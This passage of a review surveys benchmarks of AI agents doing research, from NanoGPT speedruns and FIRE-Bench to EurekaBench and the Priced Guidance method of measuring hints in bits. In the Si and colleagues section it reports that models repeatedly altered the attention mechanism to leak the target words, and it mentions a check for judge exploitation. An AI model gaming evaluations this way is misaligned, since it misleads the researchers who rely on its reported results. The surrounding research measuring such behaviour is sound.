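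Each agent consisted of a language model and a search program that gave the model 20 attempts. In the simplest program, the model wrote 20 separate scripts and kept the fastest. The most elaborate program, Multi-AIDE, also repaired scripts that crashed and wrote new variants of the best one. Without hints, no combination of model and program recovered more than 20 percent of the human speedup on average. The table gives the average share recovered with hints under Multi-AIDE.

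| Model | Pseudocode (%) | Prose (%) | Short paper (%) | All three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 43 | 17 | 25 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 7 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 16 | 16 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18 | 14 | 19 | 20 |

A low score without hints is poor evidence that a model lacked the idea, since it might well have failed to implement the idea anyway. Even with the pseudocode, when it didn't need to come up with the idea, the best model recovered less than half of the gain. Adding more information didn't reliably help. One record used FlexAttention, a software tool from August 2024 that the models had perhaps never read about. When Zhao, Magka and colleagues added its documentation to the prompt, the share of the gain that o3-mini recovered on that record fell from 10 to 6 percent.

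A high score without hints would also be ambiguous, because an agent can speed up training with a different change from the one people made. The team measured how far each agent's code had moved toward the human solution. In the runs without hints, this measure explained at most 3 percent of the variation in speedup. The tasks without hints therefore test whether an agent can improve a program, which is easier than rediscovering a particular idea.

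In another experiment, o3-mini had to build on its own work. With all three hints, it recovered about 60 percent of the first speedup. It then started the second task from its own script and recovered about 20 percent, compared with about 60 percent when it started from the human script. On the third task it recovered nothing. Its performance fell more than it would have if the steps were independent, because an imperfect solution to one step makes the next one harder. A model that had to get from a recurrent network to the transformer through several inventions of its own would face the same problem.

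### Newer models and longer searches

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of these 19 tasks with the models of 2026, but several groups have tried newer models on other versions of the speedrun. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (January 2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 propose ideas in plain language, turn them into code and run them on a GPU cluster. A search ran for ten rounds of 80 ideas each. After the first round, some ideas combined earlier successes, and the others had to be unlike anything tried so far. The agents could change anything in the training recipe, but not the evaluation program. The team locked that program after models had several times altered the attention mechanism so that it leaked the words to be predicted.

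The starting script took 35.9 minutes to reach the target loss. The best recipe, from Opus 4.5, took 19.7 minutes, and the human record at the time was 2.1 minutes. The search saved 16.2 minutes, or 48 percent of the 33.8 minutes people had saved. That percentage overstates the search's progress, because early minutes are the easiest to save. The search made training 1.8 times faster, while people had made it 17 times faster. If every halving of the time counts equally, the agents made only about a fifth of the progress people had made.

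On a second task, the search did as well as the best human entry. The agents had to improve GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, for training a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard version reached 48.0 percent accuracy, a recipe from Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4 percent, and the best student in a Stanford graduate course reached 68.8 percent on the same assignment. Sonnet's main finding was that the method worked better without two of its parts, a correction for outdated samples and a limit on the size of updates. The transformer's designers also removed an accepted part, although here the agent could test the removal in a single run, which showed the gain at once.

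Si and colleagues use the heading "best human expert" for both comparisons, but one baseline is the best solution by a student in a course, and the other is the product of a year and a half of open competition in which every contestant could build on the last record. The search also had only ten rounds, and only Opus 4.5 kept improving, while GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 stopped well before the end.

In July, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI agents, started six agents from a much later record, with a training time of about 86 seconds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR estimated very roughly that human labor costs $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. By that estimate, the best agents were worth their cost up to a budget of about $3,000, the price of a 1.2 percent speedup by human labor. Above that budget, people achieved more for the same money.

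The largest test of this kind is Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026. The company, which builds tools for training AI, ran 18 models on a version of the speedrun that let them change only the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights), its schedule and the initial weights. The score was the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. The agents had no internet access, and some ran for more than a week. They started from 3,290 steps, and the latest human entry had a claimed result of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting point and the human entry.

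| Model | Steps, best run | Gap closed (%) | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

Newer models clearly score better. Some of the difference comes from running time, since Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the promising ones. But after 24 hours Fable 5 had reached 3,010 steps, closing 41 percent of the gap, while GPT-5.5 had closed 8 percent. This result is for one narrow track, however. On *NanoGPT-Bench*, a test by the company Intology covering five months of records, the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Autoresearch recovered only 9.3 percent of human progress in about 2.7 days per run.

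### Answering a published question

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a research question to answer, rather than something to improve, as in a speedrun. Its 30 main tasks come from papers on language model behavior published at leading conferences in 2024 and 2025. An agent gets the paper's question, the data and the measure of success, and has to design the experiments, run them and write a conclusion. One question is how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information is in a long prompt. The withheld answer is that accuracy is high when the information is near the beginning or the end, and lowest when it is in the middle.

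A grading model splits the agent's conclusion and the original finding into individual claims and matches them. Suppose the paper's finding contains four claims, and the agent makes five, two of which match. Its precision is 2/5 and its recall is 2/4. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, about 44 on a scale of 100. The best average in the study was slightly higher, at 46.7, from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4. Codex with GPT-5 scored 41.9, and the open-source agent OpenHands scored 37.9 with GPT-5 and 31.9 with o4-mini. Scores varied so much between runs that a single attempt is weak evidence of an agent's ability. On one task Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect attempts and one complete failure would give.

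Since the papers are well known, Wang and colleagues checked whether the agents did better on those published before their models' knowledge cutoffs. They found no consistent advantage. On hard tasks, GPT-5 in OpenHands averaged 22.6 for earlier papers and 31.0 for later ones, but on medium tasks it averaged 44.5 for earlier papers and 23.1 for later ones. Each of these groups had only five to seven papers, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

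Most of these runs date from August 2025. The closest thing to an update, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026), uses different tasks and a different score. It tests a system called Station, in which six agents work side by side for 300 rounds. Three run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. Each agent chooses its own line of research and publishes papers that the others can read. The tasks are the research questions of three conference papers, and the team divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts before the runs. The table gives the share of these parts that each system recovered, given the same amount of experiment time.

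| Question | Station (%) | Codex Multiagent-v2 (%) | AI Scientist-v2, three models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network form internal plans? | 75.8 | 6.1 | 6.1–19.2 |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4 | 33.3 | 32.4–37.0 |
| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9 | 6.7 | 0.0–11.1 |
| Average | 62.7 | 15.4 | 14.4–20.6 |

The two rival systems used the same models as Station, so how the agents are organized makes a large difference. Du and Chung emphasize two additions to Station. A supervising agent holds the others to the research plans they proposed, and every 50 rounds the agents must stop and reconsider whether their work matters. Removing both lowered the score on the first task from 75.8 to 57.9 percent, which is still three times the best rival result. Most of Station's advantage must therefore come from something else,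 perhaps from several different models reading each other's findings.

The score on the first task warrants caution for two reasons. Chung also co-wrote the paper the task comes from, so someone who knew the answer helped set up the test. The paper also appeared in 2025, early enough for the models to have read it. Recall can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same models recovered under a fifth of the findings in the other systems.

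### Accurate predictions without an explanation

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a theory's ability to predict measurements from its ability to help people understand why they come out as they do. Its 26 problems come from neuroscience, astrophysics and four other fields, and each begins with an observation that surprised specialists. An agent has up to four hours to run experiments in a simulator or on a model, then submits an explanation and a program that makes predictions. The researchers score the program on held-out data. Two other AI models judge whether the mechanism proposed in the explanation answers each of the questions written with specialists, 306 in all. The agent must also respect basic facts of the field, which the judges check separately.

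| Agent | Predictive accuracy (%) | Insight questions answered (%) | Problems with a basic fact violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9 | 36.2 | 15 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7 | 26.9 | 16 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4 | 29.4 | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9 | 25.9 | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8 | 69.7 | 0 of 26 |

The two strongest agents predict almost as well as the human theories but explain much less. In one neuroscience task, an agent adjusted the strength of connections between simulated nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted values as the mechanism. The gap between prediction and explanation is narrowing among the Claude models. From Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1, the insight score rose from 26.9 to 42.4 percent, while accuracy rose by less than five points.

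The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the agents. The human theories are the published state of each field, and no agent had more than four hours. Many of the insight questions also come from the same human research, so the human theories are partly guaranteed to answer them. An agent that found a different and equally good explanation would get little credit. But Geng and colleagues suspect that the AI judges were too generous. When the judges had no simulator and could credit only what the agents had worked out for themselves, Fable 5.1's insight score fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent.

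For the transformer, predictive accuracy corresponds to a better translation score, and insight corresponds to understanding why the score improved. An agent could in principle find the design through its score alone. But without understanding why self-attention works, the agent would have less reason to try it outside translation.

### Three ways to miss a discovery

An agent can miss a discovery because it never proposes the idea, proposes it but can't make it work, or gets usable results but draws the wrong conclusion. The final score looks the same in each case, so researchers have to read the logs to tell which happened.

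On *NanoGPT-Bench*, the agents spent most of their computing time tuning numerical settings and rarely tried a new algorithm. Claude Code and Autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often, but tended to avoid implementing them. Rewarding success can make this worse. Si and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas that work. The average idea improved, but the best one didn't, because the model settled on a few changes that were easy to implement. A model trained this way would be less likely to suggest removing recurrence, because most attempts to do so in 2016 would have failed.

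Asking agents for novel ideas doesn't solve the problem. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 could read other contestants' public entries. Opus set a record of 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for humans, by combining and tuning what it found in them. In one phase, every idea had to pass a novelty check. Many passed, but none of those beat the starting point. It isn't clear whether the ideas were bad or the agents gave up on good ones too soon.

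The agents gave up too soon at least once. In the first round of the May runs, they tried a family of optimizers called Shampoo and SOAP and dropped it. Prime Intellect counts this among the promising directions that were abandoned early because agents often tested a new optimizer without first readjusting basic settings such as the learning rate. SOAP later became part of both agents' best recipes. In the August runs, Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique, row normalization, because of bugs in its own code. Almost every model in those runs found the same winning ideas, and their scores differed mainly because some tested the ideas more carefully than others. Agents could easily discard the transformer in the same way, because it is sensitive to its settings.

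Noise also leads agents to false conclusions. Two runs of the same training script end with slightly different losses, so an agent that tries enough variants will find some that look better by luck. In METR's test, the logs of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress, but when METR ran their final scripts again, neither was faster than the starting point. Stronger agents guard against this. Prime Intellect gave its agents an estimate of the noise that was slightly too large. Many agents measured the noise themselves, and most of the runs in which they did so ended near the top of the ranking. Fable 5 also tried combining changes that each made training worse alone, and found some pairs that helped, which an agent that rejects every change with a negative result would never find.

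When agents repeat a study that investigates a question, many of their wrong conclusions come from bad experiments. One *FIRE-Bench* task asks whether a model's medical predictions depend on the patient's race. The original researchers removed every sign of race from the clinical notes, then added a single label and compared the predictions. The agents added a label to notes that still contained other clues, so they couldn't tell what had caused a difference. Claude Code and OpenHands with GPT-5 scored zero on this task in every run. Wang and colleagues attribute most errors in the benchmark to planning and drawing conclusions, and fewer to writing or running code. They also checked whether the claims marked wrong might be discoveries that the original researchers had missed. Depending on the agent, 5 to 11 percent were plausible alternatives, and most of the others contradicted the evidence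 or had nothing to do with the question.

Stronger models still make mistakes of this kind. Fable 5.1, working on a fusion reactor problem in *EurekaBench*, noticed that one of its results might be an artifact of the simulation. It could have checked by changing one setting, but it never did. Among the six agents in Station, the more common problem was choosing easy questions. When asked how recurrent networks represent time, they put much of their effort into improving the networks' memory, where a score measured their progress, and seldom explained how the networks forget.

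### Smaller steps than the transformer

Every speedrun agent starts with GPT-2, which is a transformer, and has a long series of refinements left to find. In an April note, METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. If all of them had contributed equally, each would have made it about 4.6 percent faster. Gundlach and colleagues give a factor of about 77 for the transformer at 2017 budgets. That factor counts operations instead of time, but it is clearly much larger than the average gain from one record.

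A shallow idea can produce a large gain, so METR also judged how original each record was. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7 in the total speedup, adapted techniques for 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented for 1.6. The deepest invention was Muon, an optimizer that developers later used to train large language models such as Kimi K2. AI agents share the credit for four of the records, and METR rates all four as shallow or moderate. It adds that a random sample of recent human records would get similar ratings, so four cases aren't enough to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

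Small steps also suit a search that keeps whatever lowers the training time, because an agent can add one refinement and measure its effect within minutes. The transformer needed several changes at once, and finding it requires continuing to work on a design while it still scores badly, as researchers did with early neural translation. Fable 5's tests of paired changes are a small example of this, but none of the speedrun results shows an agent doing it with a whole architecture.

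Tasks that give the agent a question to answer don't require it to invent anything. Wang and colleagues excluded papers about new network designs and training algorithms from the main set of *FIRE-Bench* because they wanted findings that an agent could check with a modest experiment. For example, if a model is less accurate when the relevant information is in the middle of a long prompt, an agent will see this by testing ten positions. Measuring a 2016 translation system would not have revealed self-attention in the same way. *ResearchGym* (2026) is closer to the transformer case because it provides the code and data of published papers but withholds the method that each paper proposed. An agent using GPT-5 beat the existing methods in 1 of 15 attempts and completed 26.5 percent of the sub-tasks on average.

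The research question itself gives the agent a hint. Someone who asks how accuracy depends on the position of information in a prompt already suspects that position matters, so the agent can skip the many other properties that don't. Asking whether a network forms internal plans suggests that it does, since researchers seldom publish studies that find no plans. Station scored lowest on the broadest of its three questions. Du and Chung think this is because the agents had more freedom to choose a direction, though three tasks are too few to be sure.

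Geng and colleagues tested the effect directly with Fable 5.1 on two problems. Telling the agent in general terms that a good theory should be useful for later research raised the insight part of its overall score by 10.0 points on one problem and 7.9 on the other. Showing it the insight questions raised that part by 32.5 and 15.8 points. The questions contained no answers, but the agent could tell from them what was worth explaining, which the scientists who first made these observations had to work out for themselves. Researchers have begun to measure separately how much such information helps with a discovery like the transformer.

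Even an agent that isn't given a specific question learns from the test that there is something to find. Prime Intellect's agents knew there was a better method than the one they started with, and an agent that knows this has a reason to continue after fifty failures. Researchers in 2016 didn't know whether a translation model that used only attention could work.

Du and Chung also ran two tasks that had no target paper. In one, the agents studied how a language model can pass on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to another model that trains only on number sequences the first model wrote. The second model trained with LoRA, which adjusts a network through small added matrices whose size is called the rank. The agents found that the preference passed on best at intermediate ranks, and researchers independently reported the same result in a paper released after the agents' knowledge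 cutoffs. This is better evidence of discovery than a match with an older paper. But the instructions had suggested looking at sensitivity to training settings, which include rank.

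## How much of a hint a model needs to reach a later idea

Nearly every test so far gives the model some information about the answer, if only by telling it what to study. The testers know which hints they gave but not how large they were, so nobody can compare a hint like a sketch of Dijkstra's algorithm with one like a well-chosen research question. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, October 2026) measures hints in bits, counting how much information a model needs from someone who has read a paper before the model proposes the paper's idea itself.

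### Paying for each answer

The model under test, called the generator, hasn't read the target paper. It writes a multiple-choice question about the paper and assigns the answers probabilities that add up to one. A second model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks an answer, which is all it can tell the generator. If the generator gave that answer a probability of p, the hint counts as −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 3 bits for one eighth, and almost 0 for a probability close to one.

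The generator keeps asking questions until it submits an idea. A third model, the judge, then compares the idea with the summary. If the judge accepts the idea with probability q, the generator's total rises by −log₂ q bits.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet, the 2015 network with plain residual connections. The first question is which field the paper belongs to, and the generator assigns probabilities of 0.45 to language, 0.25 to robotics and 0.30 to computer vision. The guide picks vision, a hint of −log₂ 0.30, or 1.74 bits. Two more answers add 5.64 bits, for a total of 7.38. The generator then proposes residual connections, and the judge accepts. If the generator had chosen answers at random according to its own probabilities, it would have picked the same three about once in 167 attempts. Wen and colleagues made up these probabilities to explain the method, so the example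 is not evidence of how hard ResNet would be to reinvent.

### From bits to a probability

In an unguided run, the generator asks questions in the same way but draws each answer at random using its own probabilities. Wen and colleagues prove that if guided runs toward a target take K bits of guidance on average, an unguided run produces an accepted idea with probability at least 2^(−K).

The proof starts with one guided run, whose answers have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ and whose final idea the judge accepts with probability q. The sum of −log₂ of these probabilities is C, so 2^(−C) = p₁p₂…pₙq. If the run is repeated without the guide but with the generator's other random choices unchanged, the generator draws the same answers with probability p₁p₂…pₙ. When it does, it reaches the same final idea, because those answers were all it had learned from the guide. The judge again accepts that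 idea with probability q, so this route succeeds with probability 2^(−C), and any other route to an accepted idea adds to that.

The chance of success is therefore at least the average of 2^(−C) over all guided runs. Because 2^(−x) is convex, that average is at least 2^(−K), where K is the average of C. For example, if half the runs take 2 bits and half take 4, the average of 1/4 and 1/16 is 0.156, while the average of 3 bits gives 2^(−3), or 0.125.

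Every 10 bits of hint an idea needs lower the guaranteed probability of reaching it unaided by a factor of about 1,000. If an idea needs a 10-bit hint, a thousand independent unaided attempts, the number in the LessWrong proposal, have at least a 62 percent chance of including it.

### What 87 recent papers cost

For their main test, Wen and colleagues used 87 papers from May to September 2026, each the top paper of its day on a list kept by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Claude Opus 5 wrote the summaries, Claude Fable 5 was the guide and GPT-5.5 was the judge. Every run began with a map of deep learning with 3,035 entries, and the guide's answers led from a broad field to a narrow one. The guide then picked one of 11 kinds of contribution, such as a benchmark or an architecture, and after that the generator wrote its own questions. It could offer eight answers to a question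 or a list of 64 technical phrases. If the right phrase was not on the list, the guide could reveal its first two letters, which added to the size of the hint.

There are two standards for success. The "Directional" standard requires the paper's problem, its kind of contribution and a plausible mechanism. The "Essence" standard also requires the paper's central object and its defining mechanism.

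In one run, Fable 5 had to find SkillNet, a shared library of skills for AI agents. It needed 11.9 bits of hints to locate the field. By 32.8 bits it had proposed a library of reusable skills, and at 48.2 bits its proposal met the Directional standard with a shared hub whose contents another model checks. The proposal still lacked SkillNet's way of organizing skills and the relations between them. After the guide supplied the phrase "skill ontology", the proposal met the Essence standard at 64.1 bits.

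Under the Essence standard, the median number of bits needed was 69.9 for Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for GLM 5.3, a model with open weights. A mixture that picks one of the first three models at random for each run needed a median of 55.8 bits. A requirement of 69.9 bits corresponds to at least about one success in 10²¹ attempts, and 55.8 bits to at least about one in 6 × 10¹⁶.

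The mixture does so much better because different models do well on different papers. For one paper, on turning written specifications into small neural networks, Fable 5.1 needed 72.8 bits, Opus 5 needed 141.3 and Astra needed 40.2. Picking Astra at random from the three adds log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, so the mixture needs only 41.8. Some of the mixture's advantage is luck, since the number of bits a model needs for the same paper also varies from run to run.

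### A floor under the true probability

The theorem's figure of one success in 10²¹ attempts is only a minimum. The true probability could be far higher, so the figure doesn't prove that a model would never find the idea. The calculation counts a single route to the idea, while a model might reach it through thousands of other questions and wordings. A better guide might also have found a route that required less of a hint.

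Wen and colleagues also measured how many bits it took to have GLM 5.3 produce the summary of each paper word for word, and the median was 1,147. This figure also gives a valid minimum for the probability that the model states the idea, because the exact summary contains the idea. But that minimum is more than 300 powers of ten lower than the one from 102.4 bits. So although a low bit count is evidence that a model can reach an idea, a high count is almost no evidence that it can't.

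With a large enough hint, testers can measure directly how often models succeed. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, gave seven leading models only the earlier works that a paper cites and asked them to propose its idea. Over 643 papers in six fields, a judging model found a match in 3.4 to 15.0 percent of cases, depending on which model was tested. The papers and the judge differ from those in *Priced Guidance*, so subtracting one result from the other wouldn't show how many bits of help a bibliography gives. But a bibliography is plainly a big hint. The transformer paper's bibliography, for example, includes ByteNet and ConvS2S, which already work without recurrence.

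The small probabilities are also for proposing one particular paper's idea, so a model could have a tiny chance of proposing SkillNet and still propose something equally good most of the time. This matters somewhat less for the transformer because the question is about one design, though the Einstein Test would also accept a better one.

### The bits for the topic and the bits for the mechanism

A test on the transformer would give the model part of the answer in advance, because the tester would at least ask for a better network for translation. Wen and colleagues break down how many bits of hint Opus 5 needed on the 74 papers for which it met the Essence standard. The table gives the averages, and the last column includes the bits needed to meet the Directional standard first.

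| What the bits paid for | Directional standard | Essence standard |
|---|---|---|
| Field, from the map | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Kind of contribution | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Multiple-choice answers | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Technical phrases | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| Corrections to the proposal | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Submitting to the judge | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Retries | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Switching to the stricter standard | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Total | 56.8 | 72.2 |

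Naming the field and asking for a new architecture would save 15.1 bits and leave about 57. If the tester also gave everything that the Directional standard requires, only 15.4 bits would remain, which guarantees about one success in 43,000 attempts. Naming the problem would probably save an amount between these two, because a proposal that meets the Directional standard already contains part of the paper's own advance.

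A model can identify the right problem and still propose the wrong mechanism. One of the papers, DelTA, is about reinforcement learning for language models, where a single reward at the end of an answer has to be divided among its words. After 21.6 bits of hints, Opus 5 had the right problem, but it proposed estimating the value of each step by generating extra continuations from it. DelTA instead compares each word's effect on the network's weights with the combined effects of successful and failed answers. Opus 5 needed 46.4 bits in total to reach that method. Similarly, a model could know that recurrence slows translation down but propose convolutions instead of attention.

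Wen and colleagues tested no older ideas, so nobody knows how large a hint a model would need to reach the transformer. Their method does suit a vintage model, because the guide may know anything. A modern model could guide one whose training text ends in 2016. In an invented example, the vintage model gives a probability of 0.05 to removing the recurrent networks, then 0.1 to replacing them with attention within the sentence, then 0.5 to adding a position signal. The hints needed come to 4.3 + 3.3 + 1.0, or 8.6 bits, and without them the model would succeed in at least one attempt in 400 on average. The wording of the task can also supply part of the hint, since asking this model to translate "without recurrence" would give it the first 4.3 bits.

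The existing map of deep learning has an entry for attention-based and transformer architectures, so a 2016 model would learn the answer by reading it. The tester would first have to build a new map from papers published by 2016.

The vintage model's later training would also have to be good. GLM 5.2 and GLM 5.3 share a first stage of training, but GLM 5.3's improved later training reduced the median Directional hint it needed from 100.6 to 53.4 bits on a separate set of 40 papers. So a vintage model could do badly because it is poor at forming and ranking guesses, even if its reading pointed toward self-attention.

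A model might need an even larger hint because the transformer has many parts. Kimi K3, a language model whose technical report combines many new techniques, was the only one of the 87 targets for which no model met even the Directional standard. A judge that required only attention in place of recurrence would be much easier to satisfy than one that also required scaling, several heads and a position signal.

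### Judges, guides and popular papers

The theorem guarantees that the judge will accept an idea, which is useful only if the judge is right. Wen and colleagues saw some vague wording in the proposals but no more serious attempts to exploit the judge. The guide can preview the judge's verdicts without penalty and wait for a proposal that passes. Each formal submission gets a new verdict, which reduces the risk of accepting a proposal by luck, but the same model may well repeat the same mistake. Human experts didn't check whether the accepted ideas really matched, so the obvious next step is to have them check a sample.

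The guide's influence on the generator is less of a problem than it seems, because the guide is supposed to steer and every choice it makes is counted in bits. The theorem therefore holds even for a guide that gives false answers. Going back and trying the same answer again also adds bits, 5.3 for the second attempt. When Opus 5 replaced Fable 5 as the guide, the median number of bits Opus 5 needed as generator barely changed, from 45.0 to 44.9 under the Directional standard. One small gap is that the generator learns when it has met that standard. Wen and colleagues add about 2 bits for this, but the resulting guarantee applies to a slightly modified generator.

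The letter hints make the result harder to interpret. To reach the Directional standard, Opus 5 used them for 24 percent of the phrases it found, and they made up 52 percent of the total hint it needed for phrases. In those cases the right concept wasn't among its 64 guesses, and it found the phrase partly from the spelling. The letters count toward the generator's hint total, so the theorem still holds, but human researchers never get such clues from nature.

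The map similarly affects how many bits it takes to specify the topic. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the map, and all the options at each branch have equal odds, so the 11.6 bits are about what it takes to pick one of 3,035 entries blindly. They don't reflect any judgment by the generator about which fields are promising. A model that could predict where the next advance was likely would need fewer bits if it set its own odds.

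A model probably needs less of a hint for these papers than for research in general. Papers that top a popularity list tend to follow current fashions, which models can pick up from their training text. For example, five of the 87 titles contain the word "skill". Many of the papers also present benchmarks, surveys or finished systems, and all are too recent for anyone to know whether their ideas will last. An idea like the transformer, which most of the field wasn't working on, might require a much larger hint than the median.

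### Whether the models already knew the papers

Needing only a small hint would mean little if the generator had read the paper. Wen and colleagues gave each model only the title, without any subtitle, and asked it to describe the contents. A judge scored the descriptions from 0 to 100. For Opus 5, the monthly average fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for December, which shows roughly where its knowledge ends. The team excluded any paper on which a model scored 80 or more. The models' averages on the remaining 87 papers ranged from 1.5 to 27.3. The threshold is lenient, since a model could score 79 by remembering much of a paper. But the mixture needed no less of a hint for papers from May than for those from September, although one might expect it to need less if it remembered some of the earlier ones.

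In *AgentIdeaBench*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in a different test. They asked models to propose hypotheses in narrow subfields of five sciences, each built around a recent paper, and had three other models rate the proposals. Nearly all the models had knowledge cutoffs before the papers appeared, and scores didn't depend on how long after a model's cutoff the paper came out. When asked to recite the papers' background, the models reproduced almost none of the wording. Across 21 models, those that reproduced more of the papers scored slightly lower, though with so few models this could be chance.

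These checks make memory an unlikely explanation for the scores. They are weaker evidence against memory in tests of rediscovery, because *AgentIdeaBench* rates a proposal's quality and doesn't require it to match the paper, so remembering the paper would help far less than in *Priced Guidance*. The recitation check measures shared wording, so it could also miss a model that remembers an idea but not the sentences describing it.

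*AgentIdeaBench* also tested whether models produce better ideas when they search the literature themselves than when they receive a fixed set of papers. On a ten-point scale, searching raised ratings by an average of 1.21 for feasibility and 0.63 for clarity, but originality didn't change significantly. So access to every paper from 2016 might help a model work out the details of a translator without making it more likely to think of dropping recurrence.

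The originality ratings need caution, however. In an early version, the judges rated landmark papers, rewritten as proposals, lower on average than the models' own ideas (4.78 against 5.20), because they recognized the landmark ideas and marked them down as already known. Mo and colleagues largely fixed this by making the judges argue from earlier papers found in a search. On 100 pairs of computer science proposals, the revised judges agreed with the majority of human raters 77 percent of the time, and 96 percent of the time when the difference between the proposals was large. Without such a correction, a present-day judge would probably mark down a 2016 model for proposing self-attention. *Priced Guidance* avoids this problem because its judge only compares a proposal with a known target.

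### Recognizing a good idea before trying it

A model also has to recognize which of its ideas are good. *Priced Guidance* doesn't measure this, because the guide picks the ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tests it with 11,488 pairs of methods from public rankings in language processing. The model reads a research goal and descriptions of two methods, without names, dates or results, and predicts which method scored higher. It sees each pair in both orders and has to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

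On 869 test pairs, GPT-5 got 61.1 percent right. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did no better than guessing at first but reached 77.1 percent after training on the other pairs. Suppose the attention-only translator had to win ten comparisons in a row to beat 1,023 rivals. With an independent 77 percent chance of winning each comparison, it would win all ten about 7 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for coin flips. A model with this skill could greatly shorten the list of designs to test, but testing only the design it ranks first would be unwise.

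Judging the transformer would probably be harder than judging these pairs. Mule and colleagues divided the ideas from each period between training and test, so the small model had been trained on the results of similar methods from around the same time. On 705 pairs from other fields, with papers from 2024 or later, it got only 45.7 percent right and GPT-5 got 46.0. Those pairs also included methods that were closer in performance, which accounts for some of the drop. The trained models tended to favor newer methods, at least on the easiest pairs, and one version sometimes justified its choice by calling a method "more recent" although the descriptions had no dates. Favoring the newer method works well for comparing an old method with a new one, but it doesn't help with choosing between two new proposals.

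A closer test would train a model only on results published by the end of 2016 and ask it to compare an attention-only translator with an improved LSTM. Most of the winning translation systems in its training data would be recurrent, so the evidence would favor the LSTM.

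## Programs and agents that design neural networks

A direct experiment would give a working recurrent translation model to an agent that doesn't know about attention, or about the transformer as a whole, and see what it builds. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest work automates the design of neural networks. Older systems use search programs that aren't trained on text, so they have no knowledge of the transformer to remove, but they also can't reason from earlier research. Newer systems use language models, which can reason but were trained on many descriptions of the transformer.

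### Evolving a learning method from arithmetic

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) gave a search program 65 operations to combine, all of the kind students learn before calculus, such as adding two numbers, multiplying a matrix by a vector or keeping the larger of two values. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

Each candidate was a short computer program in three parts. Setup ran once and filled in starting values. Predict took an example and wrote a prediction to a fixed place in memory. Learn then received the correct answer and could change anything in memory. After training, Predict ran alone on new examples, and its error on them determined the candidate's score.

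The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it picked typically ten programs at random, copied the best one and made a random change to the copy. The change could insert or delete an instruction, alter what an instruction worked on, or rewrite a whole part of the program. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population.

Programs that learn anything are extremely rare in this space. For data with a simple linear relationship, random sampling found one acceptable program in 10 million, even though the team had limited the search to the necessary operations and made each part of the program the same length as in a known solution. Evolution found acceptable programs about five times as often, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder.

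The best-known result is an evolutionary search that rediscovered backpropagation. Real and colleagues generated data with two-layer "teacher" networks that had random weights, and searched for a program that could reproduce the teachers' outputs. With a single teacher, the winning program contained that teacher's weights as constants. With many teachers, up to 100, constants no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned the weights. To correct the first layer, this program multiplies the error by the learning rate, by each hidden unit's outgoing weight, by 1 or 0 depending on whether the unit was active, and by the input. This is the correction the chain rule gives, although the search had no operation for taking derivatives. The correction for the second layer is approximate because it leaves out how strongly each unit responded.

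This search also had a large hint, because Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and again fixed the length of each part. If limiting the operations reduced the choices from 60 to 10, it saved log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, on each of the evolved program's 14 instructions, or about 36 bits in total.

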